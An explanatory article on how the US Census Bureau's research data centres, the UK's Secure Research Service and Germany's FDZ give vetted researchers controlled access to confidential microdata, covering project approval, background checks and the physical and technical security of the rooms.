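# Secure research environments at statistical agencies: how vetted researchers use confidential microdata

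## Why agencies keep the data and bring researchers to it

National statistical agencies collect detailed information about people, households and firms, but they mostly publish totals and averages, such as an unemployment rate, a median wage or the output of the steel industry. The records behind those figures, with one row for each person, household or firm, are called microdata. Researchers want microdata because they cannot answer many questions from totals and averages alone. For example, average pay could fall because everyone earns slightly less, or because a few people lost well-paid jobs and found badly paid ones, and researchers need the individual records to tell which happened. But agencies are legally required to keep these records confidential, so they cannot simply hand them over.

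The usual compromise is a secure research environment (UK agencies say "trusted research environment"). The records stay on the agency's servers, approved outside researchers analyse them there, and staff check every result before it leaves. Three large systems work this way. The US Census Bureau manages the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), a network of secure rooms inside universities, Federal Reserve Banks and similar bodies. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service (SRS). Germany's Federal Employment Agency has a research data centre, the FDZ, at its Institute for Employment Research (IAB).

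### Why removing names is not enough

Here is an invented record from a survey of workers: female, born 14 March 1971, living in a rural Montana zip code, veterinary surgeon, divorced, two children, workplace with nine employees, earnings last year of $94,300, eleven weeks on unemployment benefit. It contains no name, address or social security number, but a neighbour could still quickly recognise the vet and learn her earnings and her time on unemployment benefit, which she may have told nobody.

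Ritchie and Smith (2018) make the same point about the Labour Force Survey in *Confidentiality and linked data*, a paper for a UK government review of privacy methods. If a friend mentions taking part, they say, her age, occupation, education, marital status and employer's industry would probably be enough to find her record. They also cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who calculated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and zip code singled out 87% of people in US census records.

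A rough count shows why the figure is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations (80 × 365 × 2). If 10,000 people live in a zip code area and their birth dates are evenly spread, about 84% of them have a combination that nobody else there has. With 100,000 residents, the share drops to about 18%. This equals Ritchie and Smith's estimate for birth date, sex and county, but the match is partly luck because counties vary so much in size.

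Firms are harder to anonymize than people. Anyone in the trade can name the largest car maker in a country and could pick out its row from employment and industry code alone. Rounding the numbers barely helps when the next firm is half the size. An agency could delete size and industry, but economists most want those variables, so Ritchie and Smith describe business microdata as either identifiable or unusable, "with no middle ground".

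An agency can sometimes release data about people in less detail, with age bands instead of birth dates, regions instead of zip codes, and high earnings capped. The FDZ does this for some of its files, but Antoni and Schmucker, in *The Research Data Centre of the German Federal Employment Agency*, report that the method generally fails for data that link several sources, because too much information is lost.

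None of this proves that anyone would try to identify people in the data. Ritchie and Smith think the standard worst case, a skilled intruder with a strong motive and good outside information, is a poor benchmark for most datasets. They describe a 2014 exercise in which the UK's Department of Energy and Climate Change asked data experts and members of the public to identify individuals in a protected file of energy data. Nobody identified anyone correctly, but some participants wrongly believed they had. The department withheld the file because it thought data that merely look identifiable carry a similar risk to its reputation.

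A better reason for keeping the data in-house is that an agency can't reliably recall a file once it has shared it. Norway publishes individuals' salary and tax details online. Ritchie and Smith point out that if the UK did the same, people in the Labour Force Survey files that academics already hold would probably become easy to identify, and ONS could never be sure it had recovered every copy. An agency that keeps the records on its own server can quickly change the terms of access.

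The law also leaves agencies little choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* traces the duty of confidentiality in the United States mainly to Title 13 of the US Code, which protects census data, and Title 26, which protects federal tax information. Title 26 also applies to most of the Census Bureau's business data, because they contain tax information.

### Five ways of giving access

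Most agencies offer data in more than one form. In rough order from least to most demanding for the researcher, these are public files, licensed files, remote execution, remote desktops and secure rooms.

Anyone can download a public file, so the agency first coarsens the records until it is willing to let anyone have them. After release, it has no control over how the file is used. Researchers can see every row, but vom Berge, Brenzel and colleagues (2026) judge in *Ein Remote-Desktop-Zugang zu amtlichen Mikrodaten in Deutschland* that such files usually hold too little detail for scientific work.

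A licensed file has more detail and goes to a particular project at a research institution. The researcher has the data on a local machine and can run any software on it. The agency relies on a contract that limits use to one purpose, forbids attempts to identify anyone, requires deletion at the end, and sets penalties for a breach. In Ritchie and Smith's experience, contracts without other controls protect data rather poorly because they have little to do with how people handle files. They add that data practitioners generally assume nobody reads the guidelines.

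With remote execution, the data stay at the agency. The researcher sends a program to the agency, which runs it on the confidential records and returns checked results. The FDZ does this through a web application called JoSuA. According to the IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*, users first test their code in their own environment, since the FDZ will not correct errors. They then upload it in a mode for internal use, in which software screens the results, blanks out risky values and displays the rest on screen, where users can view but not download them. When the code works and the researcher needs figures for a paper, a second run produces output that staff review and release.

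The researcher never sees individual records, which protects confidentiality but makes errors, such as a wage with an extra zero, hard to notice. A researcher could still work out one worker's pay by requesting the total pay of fifty workers and then the same total without that worker. However, the agency has a copy of every program, and Ritchie and Smith expect its staff to spot such a pattern quickly because genuine research does not look like that.

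A remote desktop lets the researcher see the records live and work on them with the agency's software, but only the screen image crosses the network. The agency decides which files and programs are available and what may leave the system. It has much less control over the researcher's surroundings, and someone could photograph the screen with a phone. There it relies mostly on rules, such as the ban on photographing and printing in the IAB's *Remote data access via remote desktop*.

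A secure room closes most of that gap. The researcher again sees the records live, usually in the fullest detail available, but in a place where the agency sets the rules. The data need not be stored in the room. At an FSRDC, researchers use thin clients, which are terminals with no hard drive that show the screen of a distant Census Bureau server and send back only keystrokes and mouse movements (Bondurant, 2022, *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC)*). This is technically a remote desktop, but the agency also controls the researcher's surroundings.

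Researchers do not always get more detailed data under stricter access. The table shows the arrangements that vom Berge and colleagues describe for the FDZ and for the research data centres of Germany's federal and state statistical offices.

| Access | Protection in the data | Where the data sit | Where the researcher sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Safe for anyone to hold | Anywhere | Anywhere |
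| Licensed file | Heavily coarsened | Research institution | Research institution |
| Remote execution | Names and addresses removed | Data centre | Anywhere |
| Remote desktop | Moderately coarsened | Data centre | Research institution |
| Secure room | Names and addresses removed | Data centre | Data centre |

Remote desktops normally give researchers less detailed data than secure rooms do. On the prevailing reading of German law, showing someone a record on a screen counts as transmitting it, and the centres may normally transmit only data that would take disproportionate effort to trace to a person. With remote execution, the user sees no records, so the analysis can run on the same detailed data as in the secure room.

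Agencies combine these controls, and many now plan them under five headings called the Five Safes. Ritchie (2008) gave an early version in *Secure access to confidential microdata* while working at ONS. ONS admits only work with a valid statistical purpose (safe projects), and researchers who come on site must first take a training course (safe people). ONS removes names and other direct identifiers (safe data), the computing environment has no email or internet (safe settings), and a member of staff clears every result (safe outputs). The headings overlap on purpose because no single control gives a guarantee at a reasonable cost. Ritchie treated safe data as the weakest control, and his team always assumed when planning that the data were unsafe.

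### How the rooms came about

American economists were asking for something like an FSRDC thirty years before one existed. A history of the program in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2007 Research Report* (2008) describes a 1964 discussion of regional data centers at universities. The confidentiality law and the cost of preparing clean data were obstacles. Instead, Bureau employees did the work on outsiders' behalf, which was very slow. In 1965 the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches began a project that matched research spending to manufacturing records, and only Bureau employees could use the microdata. A final draft appeared at a conference in 1975.

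The Bureau founded its Center for Economic Studies in 1982 to link each factory's records across years and open them to qualified researchers. Outside researchers could send in programs for staff to run, a manual form of remote execution, or swear the Bureau's oath of confidentiality and work at its headquarters in Maryland. Staff also studied whether they could make a public file of business records, and concluded in 1990 that they could not make one that kept firms' answers confidential.

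That left travel as the main obstacle. In 1992 the center's director, Robert McGuckin, proposed opening secure sites closer to researchers, at universities or in the Bureau's regional offices. The first site outside headquarters opened in the Boston regional office in 1994. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Boston* page, it moved in 2002 to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation in nearby Cambridge.

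The network grew slowly at first and had nine centers by 2007. Until that year it mainly gave researchers access to the Census Bureau's own collections. Then the National Center for Health Statistics began to provide some of its data through the centers, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality agreed to open its survey of medical spending. America's DataHub's *FSRDC Access Topic* (2023) reports 33 centers, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page listed 37 in February 2026. By November 2025 seven federal agencies were full partners, including the Federal Reserve Board and the statistical arm of the Internal Revenue Service. Others, such as the Social Security Administration, supplied data without being full partners.

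The British and German services both date from 2004. In January of that year, ONS began a pilot called the Virtual Microdata Laboratory with ten academic users, all working on business data. Ritchie notes that Denmark was then the only other European country to use thin clients for this purpose. ONS renamed the laboratory the Secure Research Service in November 2017. In *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*, South and Corti put its size at about 1,900 researchers and 800 live projects.

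A commission that Germany's federal research ministry set up in 1999 recommended that public data producers open research data centres. Antoni and Schmucker explain that the Federal Employment Agency placed its centre, the FDZ, at the IAB because only the institute had legal permission to store the agency's administrative records permanently. More than 1,000 researchers a year now use the FDZ, according to the IAB's *Collecting Data for Employment Research for 20 Years*.

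### One project from application to table

Suppose an economist in Chicago wants to know what people earn in the ten years after their factory closes. She needs records that link workers to employers, and the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) hold them. She first calls the RDC administrator at the local center, who is a Census Bureau employee. *Georgetown Federal Statistical Research Data Center* (O'Hara and Leathard, 2019) describes the administrator's job as helping researchers develop proposals and enforcing the security rules.

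With that help she submits a proposal through the Standard Application Process, a web portal that covers 16 federal statistical agencies and units. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require this of anyone who wants to use the Bureau's restricted data at an FSRDC. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether she needs confidential records and whether the work would benefit the Bureau. The agency that supplied the records may also have to agree. If she wants the Bureau to match outside data to its own, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* also requires a signed agreement from every owner of those data and payment of the estimated cost to the host institution, which houses the center.

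After her project is approved, she must still pass a background check and take a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Together these give her Special Sworn Status and expose her to the same penalties as a Bureau employee. (The FDZ instead relies on a contract with the researcher's institution, which sets out the permitted uses and the sanctions.) She can then use a thin client in the secure room to open her project's files on the Bureau's server and start writing code. This work resembles ordinary research, except that she cannot email herself a chart.

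The researcher wants to take out only a small table, perhaps forty numbers showing average earnings for men and women in each year before and after a plant closure. She asks the Census Bureau to release it, and staff check that no figure exposes a particular worker or plant. They would probably reject a row based on a handful of people from one factory, and she would merge it with another row and ask again. Once staff approve the table, she can publish it in a journal.

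## Approving the project and vetting the researcher

Before an outsider can see any records, the Census Bureau decides whether it wants the project and whether it trusts the researcher. Two sections of Title 13 govern both decisions. As the Congressional Research Service explains, section 9 lets only sworn officers and employees examine individual records. Section 23 lets the Bureau take on temporary staff from universities, companies and other agencies to help with its own work, provided they swear to follow the same confidentiality rules. The Chicago economist is therefore legally a temporary staff member rather than a member of the public with permission to see the data, and many of the Bureau's questions about her project concern whether she would help with its work.

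### From first conversation to decision

She begins by sending the RDC administrator two or three pages on her question, the datasets she wants, her method and the results she hopes to take out. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), applicants should expect to write several drafts with the administrator, and those who start from a grant application often have to revise it heavily. The executive director of the local center must also agree to accept her before she submits the proposal.

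Researchers submit the formal application through the Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal. Congress called for a common process in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, issued the policy for it in December 2022. The 16 agencies and units on the portal share one data catalog, one basic form and one set of standard review criteria, but each agency still decides on applications for its own data. According to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026), an agency starts collecting security paperwork only after it has approved the application.

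At the Census Bureau, at least two subject specialists and the policy office review the proposal. Other staff check the risk of disclosure and whether the Bureau can supply the data. The Bureau allows up to twelve weeks for this, and agencies that supplied some of the records may then review the proposal themselves.

Reviewers often ask for changes. In 2000 the Census Bureau returned roughly 30% of initial proposals for revision, and the SAP Portal's *Application History* for one Bureau project shows an approval on the fourth submission. Current approval rates for FSRDC projects are harder to find. The portal's *IRS Statistics of Income Division* page covers a separate program in which outside researchers work with staff of the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It lists 242 applications, of which the IRS had approved 34, turned down 143 and was still reviewing 65. That program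 has its own call for proposals, so these figures are a poor guide to an FSRDC applicant's chances.

The U.S. Census Bureau judges each proposal on seven criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Statistical purpose | Will the researcher use the data only for statistics, and not for commercial, regulatory or enforcement ends? |
| Allowed use | Do Title 13, the Privacy Act and the agreements with data suppliers permit the project? |
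| Program benefit | Does the project offer at least one of 13 listed benefits to the Bureau? |
| Disclosure protection | Can the researcher publish the results without exposing a person or firm? |
| Demonstrated need | Would public data fail to answer the question? |
| Feasibility | Can this team finish in the time proposed, with data and facilities that the Bureau has? |
| Public trust | Would the project leave the Bureau's credibility intact among data users, survey respondents and others with a stake in its work? |

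Scientific merit is not a separate criterion, though it was once closer to being one. The Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, a history that runs to 2002, lists scientific integrity among the selection factors, with support from a science funder as evidence of it. Applicants still write a short discussion of the literature, partly to show merit.

Public trust is the vaguest of the seven, and it gives the Bureau a lot of discretion. The Bureau bans projects that bring in data revealing individuals' party affiliation, such as voter registrations or campaign donations. It warns that it may turn down projects on other sensitive topics or populations, and advises researchers to ask the administrator early if their project might be affected. It also expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations.

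### Need and benefit

Need is one of the two criteria that most affect what researchers write in their applications. To demonstrate it, an applicant has to name the variables missing from public files and explain why the research question depends on them. Someone studying Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, might need each family's county because counties help run the program, and public files may not give that much geographic detail. A researcher who mainly wants a large set of tables will probably fail this test, and the Bureau would tell her to order a special tabulation from its staff.

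The benefit requirement is less familiar to academics. Most of the 13 benefits involve work on the Bureau's own data and methods, such as finding miscoded industries, improving how staff fill in missing answers, or checking whether a survey question still makes sense. In one example from the guidelines, researchers linked the Bureau's business records to outside data on mergers and acquisitions. They checked how many known acquisitions appeared in the Bureau's business register, its master list of firms and workplaces, and reported the mismatches to Bureau staff. Other projects examined what happened when the Bureau replaced the long form of the ten-yearly census with a continuous survey. People might report a different journey to work in January than in April, and changing a question's wording could also shift the answers.

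Criterion 11 is much broader and covers estimates that describe the population. The Bureau counts averages and regression coefficients (numbers that summarise how one variable moves with another) as such estimates. Most FSRDC proposals cite this benefit. The requirement is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, since an ordinary economics paper about American workers or firms can qualify through its results.

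The Census Bureau holds researchers to what they promised. The lead researcher reports each year on progress towards the promised benefits, and the project must produce at least one working paper and one technical report that Bureau staff could use to reproduce the work. *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) requires a researcher who wants another Census dataset or has a new idea to ask for a wider scope or submit a new proposal. The Bureau rarely widens a project's scope, never does so more than twice, and will not release results outside the approved scope.

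### The stricter rule for tax data

Most of the Bureau's business files contain tax information, so economists who study firms usually have to follow a second set of rules. Tax law lets the IRS give the Bureau this information only for the census and related statistical work. The predominant purpose of an FSRDC project that uses it must be to contribute to the programs in chapter 5 of Title 13, which are the main censuses and their related surveys and estimates. The Bureau now uses the term "predominant purpose" for all its projects, but when a project uses tax data, the IRS also reviews the proposal and only nine of the 13 benefits count. The project must deliver at least two of those nine.

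The rule came out of a dispute between the IRS and the Bureau. Every three years the IRS inspects how the Bureau protects tax data. Greenia, in *Developing Adoptable Disclosure Protection Techniques*, gives an IRS official's account of the inspection that began in 1999, which found projects that had used tax data without explicit IRS approval. The IRS was also at fault, because it had never made clear that the Bureau needed such approval or how to get it. Greenia and Mazur (2006), in *IRS Data, Data Users, and Data Sharing*, add that the inspection raised concerns about the research data centers in particular, and about whether their use of tax data had a legally authorised purpose. Neither account mentions a leak.

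The Census Bureau and the IRS could not agree on their own about the Bureau's use of tax data. The Bureau had been told to use existing government records as much as possible, and the IRS had been told to hand over as little tax data as necessary. The Office of Management and Budget brokered an understanding on the basis that the Bureau had to meet IRS safeguards but that cutting off the data was not an option. This led to the two agencies' *Criteria for the Review and Approval of Census Projects* (2000), which took effect that September.

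The agreement lists nine acceptable purposes, including better data quality, new methods of collection, links between records over time, and estimates of the population and its characteristics. Their wording is almost identical to that of the nine benefits tax projects can cite in 2026. In 2000 a project needed only one, so the written requirement has since become stricter.

Greenia takes "predominant" to mean more than 50% of the purpose, and reports that the agencies wanted approvals close to that threshold to be rare. Reviewers probably can't measure the purpose of a regression that precisely, so they presumably judge it by how convincing the benefits look in the proposal.

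At first the Bureau and the IRS reviewed proposals at the same time. The IRS soon found that it was reviewing proposals the Bureau then rejected, so it began to wait for the Bureau's approval. The IRS checks the project's purpose and whether the researcher has asked for more tax data than she needs, and leaves the scientific review to the Bureau. When a project ends, the researcher has to certify what it delivered. The agencies agreed to accept a failure to deliver if she had made a good-faith effort and documented it. They also told researchers that a dishonest proposal might get past both reviews, but that cheating would destroy the arrangement for everyone.

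### The factory-closure proposal

Demonstrated need is the easiest requirement for the Chicago economist's study of factory closures to meet, because no public file links each worker to a particular plant and tracks both for ten years.

A researcher studying how plant closures affect workers' earnings has to know when each plant closed. The business records that show this contain tax information, so her project must offer the Bureau two benefits. The earnings estimates themselves fall under criterion 11. For the second benefit, her administrator might suggest studying false closures in the business register. A plant can disappear from the register because it shut, or because a new owner took over and the identification number changed. If 200 people worked there in March and 170 of them appear together in June under a new number, the plant was probably sold. She could list such cases by industry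 and size and write a technical report on how often sales appear in the register as closures. The report would help the Bureau improve the register (criterion 8), and she has to do the work anyway, since false closures would make her estimates of earnings losses too small. The Bureau recommends this kind of overlap between a project's benefits and its research.

She also cuts her closing appeal to Congress to spend more on retraining, and she drops her plan to test whether laid-off workers switch parties, because it would require voter registrations, which the ban covers. Her table of losses by county and industry would have many cells with only a handful of workers. She replaces it with results for broad groups of states, because projects using the Bureau's linked records of workers and employers must draw their results from at least three states. The IRS then has to agree that the project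 mainly serves census programs. She has a reasonable case, since the proposal now opens with the technical report on false closures.

### Checking the person

The economist can apply for Special Sworn Status only after the Bureau has approved her project, because she doesn't need it before then. She fills in forms, gives her fingerprints, supplies a notarised document and takes online training. An online background check follows, covering where she has lived, her foreign travel, education, jobs and references, and the last step is an interview. The Bureau does the initial review. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background investigations for much of the federal government, does the interview and the final review. The process usually takes several months.

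A researcher who passes the vetting takes a lifelong oath, but she must renew her status every year, with fresh training. Everyone who works in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center takes the course on tax data, even if their project uses none, because they might see some in the room.

The researcher does not have to be an American citizen, but she must have the backing of a US institution and must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months. These rules exclude researchers based abroad, including Americans, and many people who have recently moved to the country. A foreign doctoral student who first arrived in August 2026 could not meet the residency rule until August 2029, around the start of the fourth year of the degree.

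The residency rule has a sharp cutoff at about two years abroad. An American who comes home after 24 months in London has lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and can apply at once. After 25 months in London, she would have only 35 months at home, and waiting another month would not help, because each new month at home replaces an older one in the five-year window. If officials count strictly, she must wait three years, until the London months begin to drop out.

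Even after approval, researchers may not work on the data from overseas, and the Bureau suspends the status of anyone who works outside the country for three months or more. They can reapply when they return. A co-author abroad can still belong to the team without access to the data, but can discuss only results that the Bureau has cleared.

### Accreditation in Britain and contracts in Germany

The UK also approves the person and the project separately, but its legal test is different. Researchers access SRS data mainly under the Digital Economy Act 2017 or the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. The 2017 Act requires research to be in the public interest, but doesn't require it to improve the work of ONS.

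British practice was once closer to American practice. Greenia quotes a UK protocol from about 2003 that allowed access only where it "will result in a significant statistical benefit", and remarks that this seemed to require guaranteed success, whereas the American agencies accepted honest failure.

Researchers now use separate online systems for the two approvals. One service accredits all researchers and another handles projects for the SRS, according to *Office for National Statistics Research Accreditation Service has now closed* (2025) by ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research with government records. The Research Accreditation Panel oversees the approval of projects under both Acts.

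The UK is unusually open about which projects it approves. Anyone can download the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers*, which list each accredited project with its researchers, the law it relies on, the protected data it uses, where the analysis takes place and the date of accreditation. The authority also publishes a list of accredited researchers. The SAP Portal publishes project titles, requested datasets and outcomes, but its agency pages do not list the researchers alongside them.

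Suppose the economist moves to Manchester and proposes the same study with British data. She applies for accreditation as a researcher and, separately, for the project. She can argue that the study serves the public interest because its evidence on lost earnings could help government decide how to support laid-off workers. Linking it to retraining policy would probably strengthen her argument. She may still want to check for false closures, because her results depend on them, but she no longer needs to present the check as a benefit to ONS. She would still have to explain why she needs the confidential records and how she would protect the people in them. If the panel approves, her name and project go on the registers.

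She might also start with an exploratory project, which the UK accredits on the condition that the researcher publishes no results from it. The Census Bureau's history describes a less flexible approach, in which researchers cannot casually browse the data and must specify samples and results as far as possible before they begin. The history acknowledges that this is difficult for people who have never used the data.

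Germany judges the project mainly by its subject. Section 75 of Book X of the Social Code opens these records to specific scientific projects on social benefits, the labour market or occupations, and a study of factory closures fits easily. The researcher applies to the FDZ. If the FDZ accepts the project, it signs a data use agreement with her institution. Researchers must then follow the IAB's *Manuals for Remote Data Access and On-Site Use* and separate binding guidelines on writing programs and presenting results. Germany therefore exercises much of its control over researchers through the contract with their institution and the code they submit.

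### Does the benefit test steer research?

A benefit test gives an agency a say in what outsiders study. A strict reading of the test would admit an economist with a modest question and a plan to clean up the business register, but reject one with an important question about tax avoidance and nothing to offer the Bureau. Greenia writes approvingly that the culture of the two agencies "colonized prospective researchers", who learned to propose work within scope because it improved their chances of approval and might shorten the review.

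The Census Bureau replies that the law allows temporary staff only to assist its work, so it could not admit good research that does not help the Bureau. In the handbook, it tells researchers that it uses people with Special Sworn Status "to further its agenda" and that nobody has a right to the appointment. It adds that the arrangement has in practice benefited researchers and their fields as well.

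This is a good answer to the complaint that the Bureau is being selfish, but it does little to settle whether the rule is good for research. Congress could write a different rule, as the British law shows.

It is hard to say how much difference the test makes in practice. For research on households that does not use tax data, criterion 11 is so broad that the main burden is probably the time it takes to write the technical report. The test restricts projects with tax data more, because the researcher needs another benefit, most often a study of the data themselves, and because a project mainly about tax policy should fail the predominant-purpose test. The Bureau's caution about sensitive topics may matter more than either, since researchers cannot easily tell in advance what it will consider too sensitive.

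Researchers discuss their ideas with administrators long before they submit anything through the portal. If a project offers the Bureau nothing, they will often drop it or add a chapter on data quality before a reviewer sees it, so a count of rejected proposals would miss these cases.

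## Inside the secure room

Once the Chicago economist has Special Sworn Status, the Census Bureau gives her a badge for the local FSRDC. The room has desks, a printer and about nine thin clients, but no data files, because the records are stored on servers at the Bureau's computer center in Bowie, Maryland. The Bureau uses the room to control who can see the screens and what people can take out.

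### Walls, door and cameras

The host institution has to provide a room that meets the Census Bureau's specifications. The Bureau's *Guidelines for the Development and Operation of a Federal Statistical Research Data Center* (2017) list the room's features but don't explain every one, though most of the reasons are easy to work out.

| Layer | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|
| Walls that run from the floor slab to the slab above | Someone climbing over a partition through the space above a false ceiling |
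| Solid-core doors, and as few as possible | Forced entry, or a side entrance that nobody watches |
| Locks, bars or frosted film on windows and skylights | Break-ins, and people outside reading the screens |
| Bars or heavy mesh on large air ducts | Someone crawling in |
| Badge readers | Entry by people without approval |
| Motion sensors and alarms | Entry when the room should be empty |
| Security cameras | Misconduct by people who are allowed in |
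| Inspections before opening and during operation | Faults in the other layers, including ones that appear later |

The host builds the walls and installs the alarms, but the Office of Security at the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, runs the badge system and the cameras. A university therefore can't let someone in by issuing its own badge. Office of Security staff can watch the camera recordings at Census headquarters. The router and the security equipment are usually in the RDC administrator's office, which must also be secure.

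Hosts send floor plans and photographs to the Bureau early, since changing the plans is cheaper than altering a finished room. The Office of Security comments on the plans without promising approval, then inspects the room once it is built. The host must fix any problems before the room can open.

The cameras matter because researchers often work unsupervised. The guidelines require an administrator on site for at least 20 hours a week, or about 12% of the time. Most researchers can also use the room at night and on holidays, when they may well be alone with the data.

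The solid walls and alarms make it harder to tamper with the terminals. A burglar who got in overnight would find no records on the thin clients, which store nothing, and no loose papers if researchers had followed the rules. But the burglar could attach a device that recorded whatever a terminal displayed, and collect it later.

### Why the tax rules cover every room

The Bureau also has a legal reason to build this way. According to the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* page, researchers with approved projects can open files containing federal tax information at FSRDCs, so every room must meet IRS Publication 1075, the security rulebook for agencies that receive tax data. Researchers who only want a health survey must follow these rules too, just as they must take the tax-data course. The Bureau could keep tax data out of some rooms, but those rooms would be of little use to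 economists who study firms.

The basic requirement in the draft 2026 revision of the IRS's *Publication 1075* is two barriers between tax information and anyone with no need to see it. For example, a cleaner may have a key to a locked room if the tax papers inside are in a locked cabinet. If the papers are on a desk, the cleaner may have a key to the building but not to the room. During working hours, an authorised employee with a badge can also serve as a barrier, and an authorised employee must be present whenever cleaners work near unsecured tax information.

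Under the draft, agencies should also position the cameras so that they do not record tax information, presumably because the footage would otherwise need the same protection as the tax records. Cameras placed this way can show a researcher holding a phone up to a screen, but not which firm's record was on it. To find that out, investigators would have to match the time on the video with the server's log of the researcher's activity.

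Badge logs have a similar use. Under the draft, agencies must review both successful and failed entry attempts every month. They must also forbid "tailgating", or following someone else through a door, because the log would then omit the second person's name.

### A session at the thin client

Researchers may not bring laptops, tablets, USB drives or discs into the Census Bureau's secure rooms. Each researcher must use their own badge at the door, even if a colleague has just opened it. They may not let anyone else in except in an emergency, and the Bureau's handbook applies this rule to cleaners, security guards and researchers who have forgotten their badges.

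She then logs in to the Bureau's virtual desktop, a computer session that runs on the Bureau's servers and appears on her thin client. Her user name is sometimes called a "James Bond ID". If she goes more than 24 days without logging in or changing her password, the system disables her account and she has to ask the administrator to restore it. This can easily happen to someone who teaches for a term and returns to her research in the holidays.

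She logs in again from the virtual desktop, with the same user name and password, to the Integrated Research Environment, the Linux system that holds her project space. The space is a set of folders with the files listed in her approved proposal. Co-authors who also have access share it. If she worked on a second FSRDC project, it would have a separate space.

The files contain no names, addresses or social security numbers for the workers. The Bureau assigns each worker a made-up code, which lets the researcher link records about the same person. For example, she could follow worker 4471 from a factory that shut down to a warehouse job two years later.

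When she runs a regression, the server in Bowie does the calculation and sends the screen image back over an encrypted connection. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* page lists Stata, SAS, R, Python and MATLAB among the available software. She has no internet connection, so she can't look up error messages online. The Bureau keeps software manuals and data documentation on an internal site instead.

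A researcher can also print, so the room sometimes holds confidential data on paper. Every printer adds a watermark saying that the law prohibits disclosure. If a page contains tax information, she must log when she prints and shreds it. Before going home, she logs off or locks the terminal, and she shreds her papers or locks them in a cabinet.

### What researchers may say, write and carry

The rules about conversation are probably harder to get used to than the badge. Suppose the economist finds that workers lose a fifth of their earnings after a closure. Under the handbook, she can't tell her co-author over dinner until the Bureau has cleared the result, even if the co-author also has Special Sworn Status and works on the same project. She can't say whether the effect is positive or negative, or describe a general pattern. She also can't email the result from memory, even to a Bureau employee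 and even if she is sure it would pass review.

A researcher whose co-author is in the Boston FSRDC can discuss the project with that co-author by phone, if the center provides one. They can't discuss uncleared results, but both can view the output in their shared project space.

The ban also covers facts that are not results. Telling someone that a particular company appears in the files is a disclosure, because with tax records it would reveal that the company filed a return. Some of the thresholds that reviewers use to check results are confidential too. The handbook describes casual browsing of the data as illegal.

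The economist can take notes by hand, but she must treat them as confidential and leave them in the room. If she wants to take them home, she has to type them up and submit them for review.

The Bureau has published two different sets of rules about phones. Its researcher-experience page, last revised in September 2025, says that researchers may bring a phone but use it only for emergencies. The February 2026 handbook is newer, and researchers must know and follow it. It lets them keep a phone with them and listen to downloaded music through wired or Bluetooth headphones. They may not call, text, email, stream or browse the web in the room, and if the phone rings they must go outside to answer.

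Researchers keep their phones with them, so each has a camera in the secure room. The handbook's section on phones does not mention photographs, although its ban on taking out uncleared data clearly covers them. A dishonest researcher could photograph the screen in a second and would be caught only if someone noticed it on the security footage. Phones are not allowed in German and British secure rooms.

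### German data in other people's rooms

The FDZ's original guest workplaces are in Nuremberg. Like an FSRDC, they have no internet and no way to copy files to a USB drive. The software is more limited. Antoni and Schmucker report that guests may use R or MATLAB only for tasks that Stata can't perform. In its manual *On-site visits*, IAB recommends that every project visit a guest workplace or use the remote desktop before trying remote execution. Preparing complicated data takes a long time and is much easier when the researcher can see them.

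Few researchers live near Nuremberg, so the FDZ has put access points in other institutions. The IAB's *Contact details for FDZ locations* page lists 23 sites in nine countries. Seven are in Germany, including Nuremberg, seven are elsewhere in the European Union, and nine are in the United States, Canada and the UK. The FDZ had 16 sites in 2019. Some are very small. LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, has a single desk for German data, according to its *Safe Room* page.

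None of the partners needs a copy of the data. Heining and Bender (2012), in *Technical and organisational measures for remote access to the micro data*, described how the system worked when there were only six sites outside Nuremberg. At the German partner sites, a visit went like this:

1. The FDZ sent the partner a list of researchers with valid contracts, and a supervisor there checked the visitor's passport or identity card against it.
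2. The supervisor unlocked the room. The thin client inside could open only one preset web page, which led to the FDZ's server in Nuremberg.
3. The visitor entered a personal user name and password, which the supervisor did not know.
4. The supervisor entered a separate connection password, which the visitor did not know.
5. The server displayed the visitor's project folder over an encrypted link. If the terminal sat idle, the link closed and the supervisor had to enter the connection password again.

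Neither the supervisor nor the researcher could open the data alone. The supervisor had no project account, and the researcher could not connect without the supervisor, even if the room was unlocked. The FDZ now splits a new user's first password in half and sends one part by email and the other by post.

The supervisor also had to stay while the visitor worked. Heining and Bender say that supervisors stopped visitors from copying anything off the screen by hand, and that visitors could not use phones, cameras or their own computers, or contact anyone outside the room. The same rules applied in Nuremberg.

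Supervision on this scale limits the opening hours. The Luxembourg room is open 24 hours a week, and Dresden has regular hours only on Mondays and Wednesdays. An FSRDC with nine terminals could in theory provide 1,512 terminal-hours a week, compared with 24 in Luxembourg, though nobody uses an FSRDC that heavily. The difference partly reflects how the agencies treat researchers before they arrive. The Census Bureau spends months checking a researcher's background and then lets her work alone, whereas the FDZ relies on a contract and has someone supervise her. It is hard to say which is safer, because a supervisor can stop a researcher from writing down a wage, while a background check might exclude people who would try.

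German law generally treats displaying a record as transmitting it, so some legal problems remain even when the files stay in Nuremberg. The FDZ applies stricter rules to sites outside the EU, and makes the data less detailed before anyone can view them in the United States, Canada or the UK. According to the IAB's *On-site Use and Remote Data Access* page, this takes so much work that the FDZ will not do it for research stays of less than nine months. Once the FDZ has reduced the detail, the project can't return to the original version.

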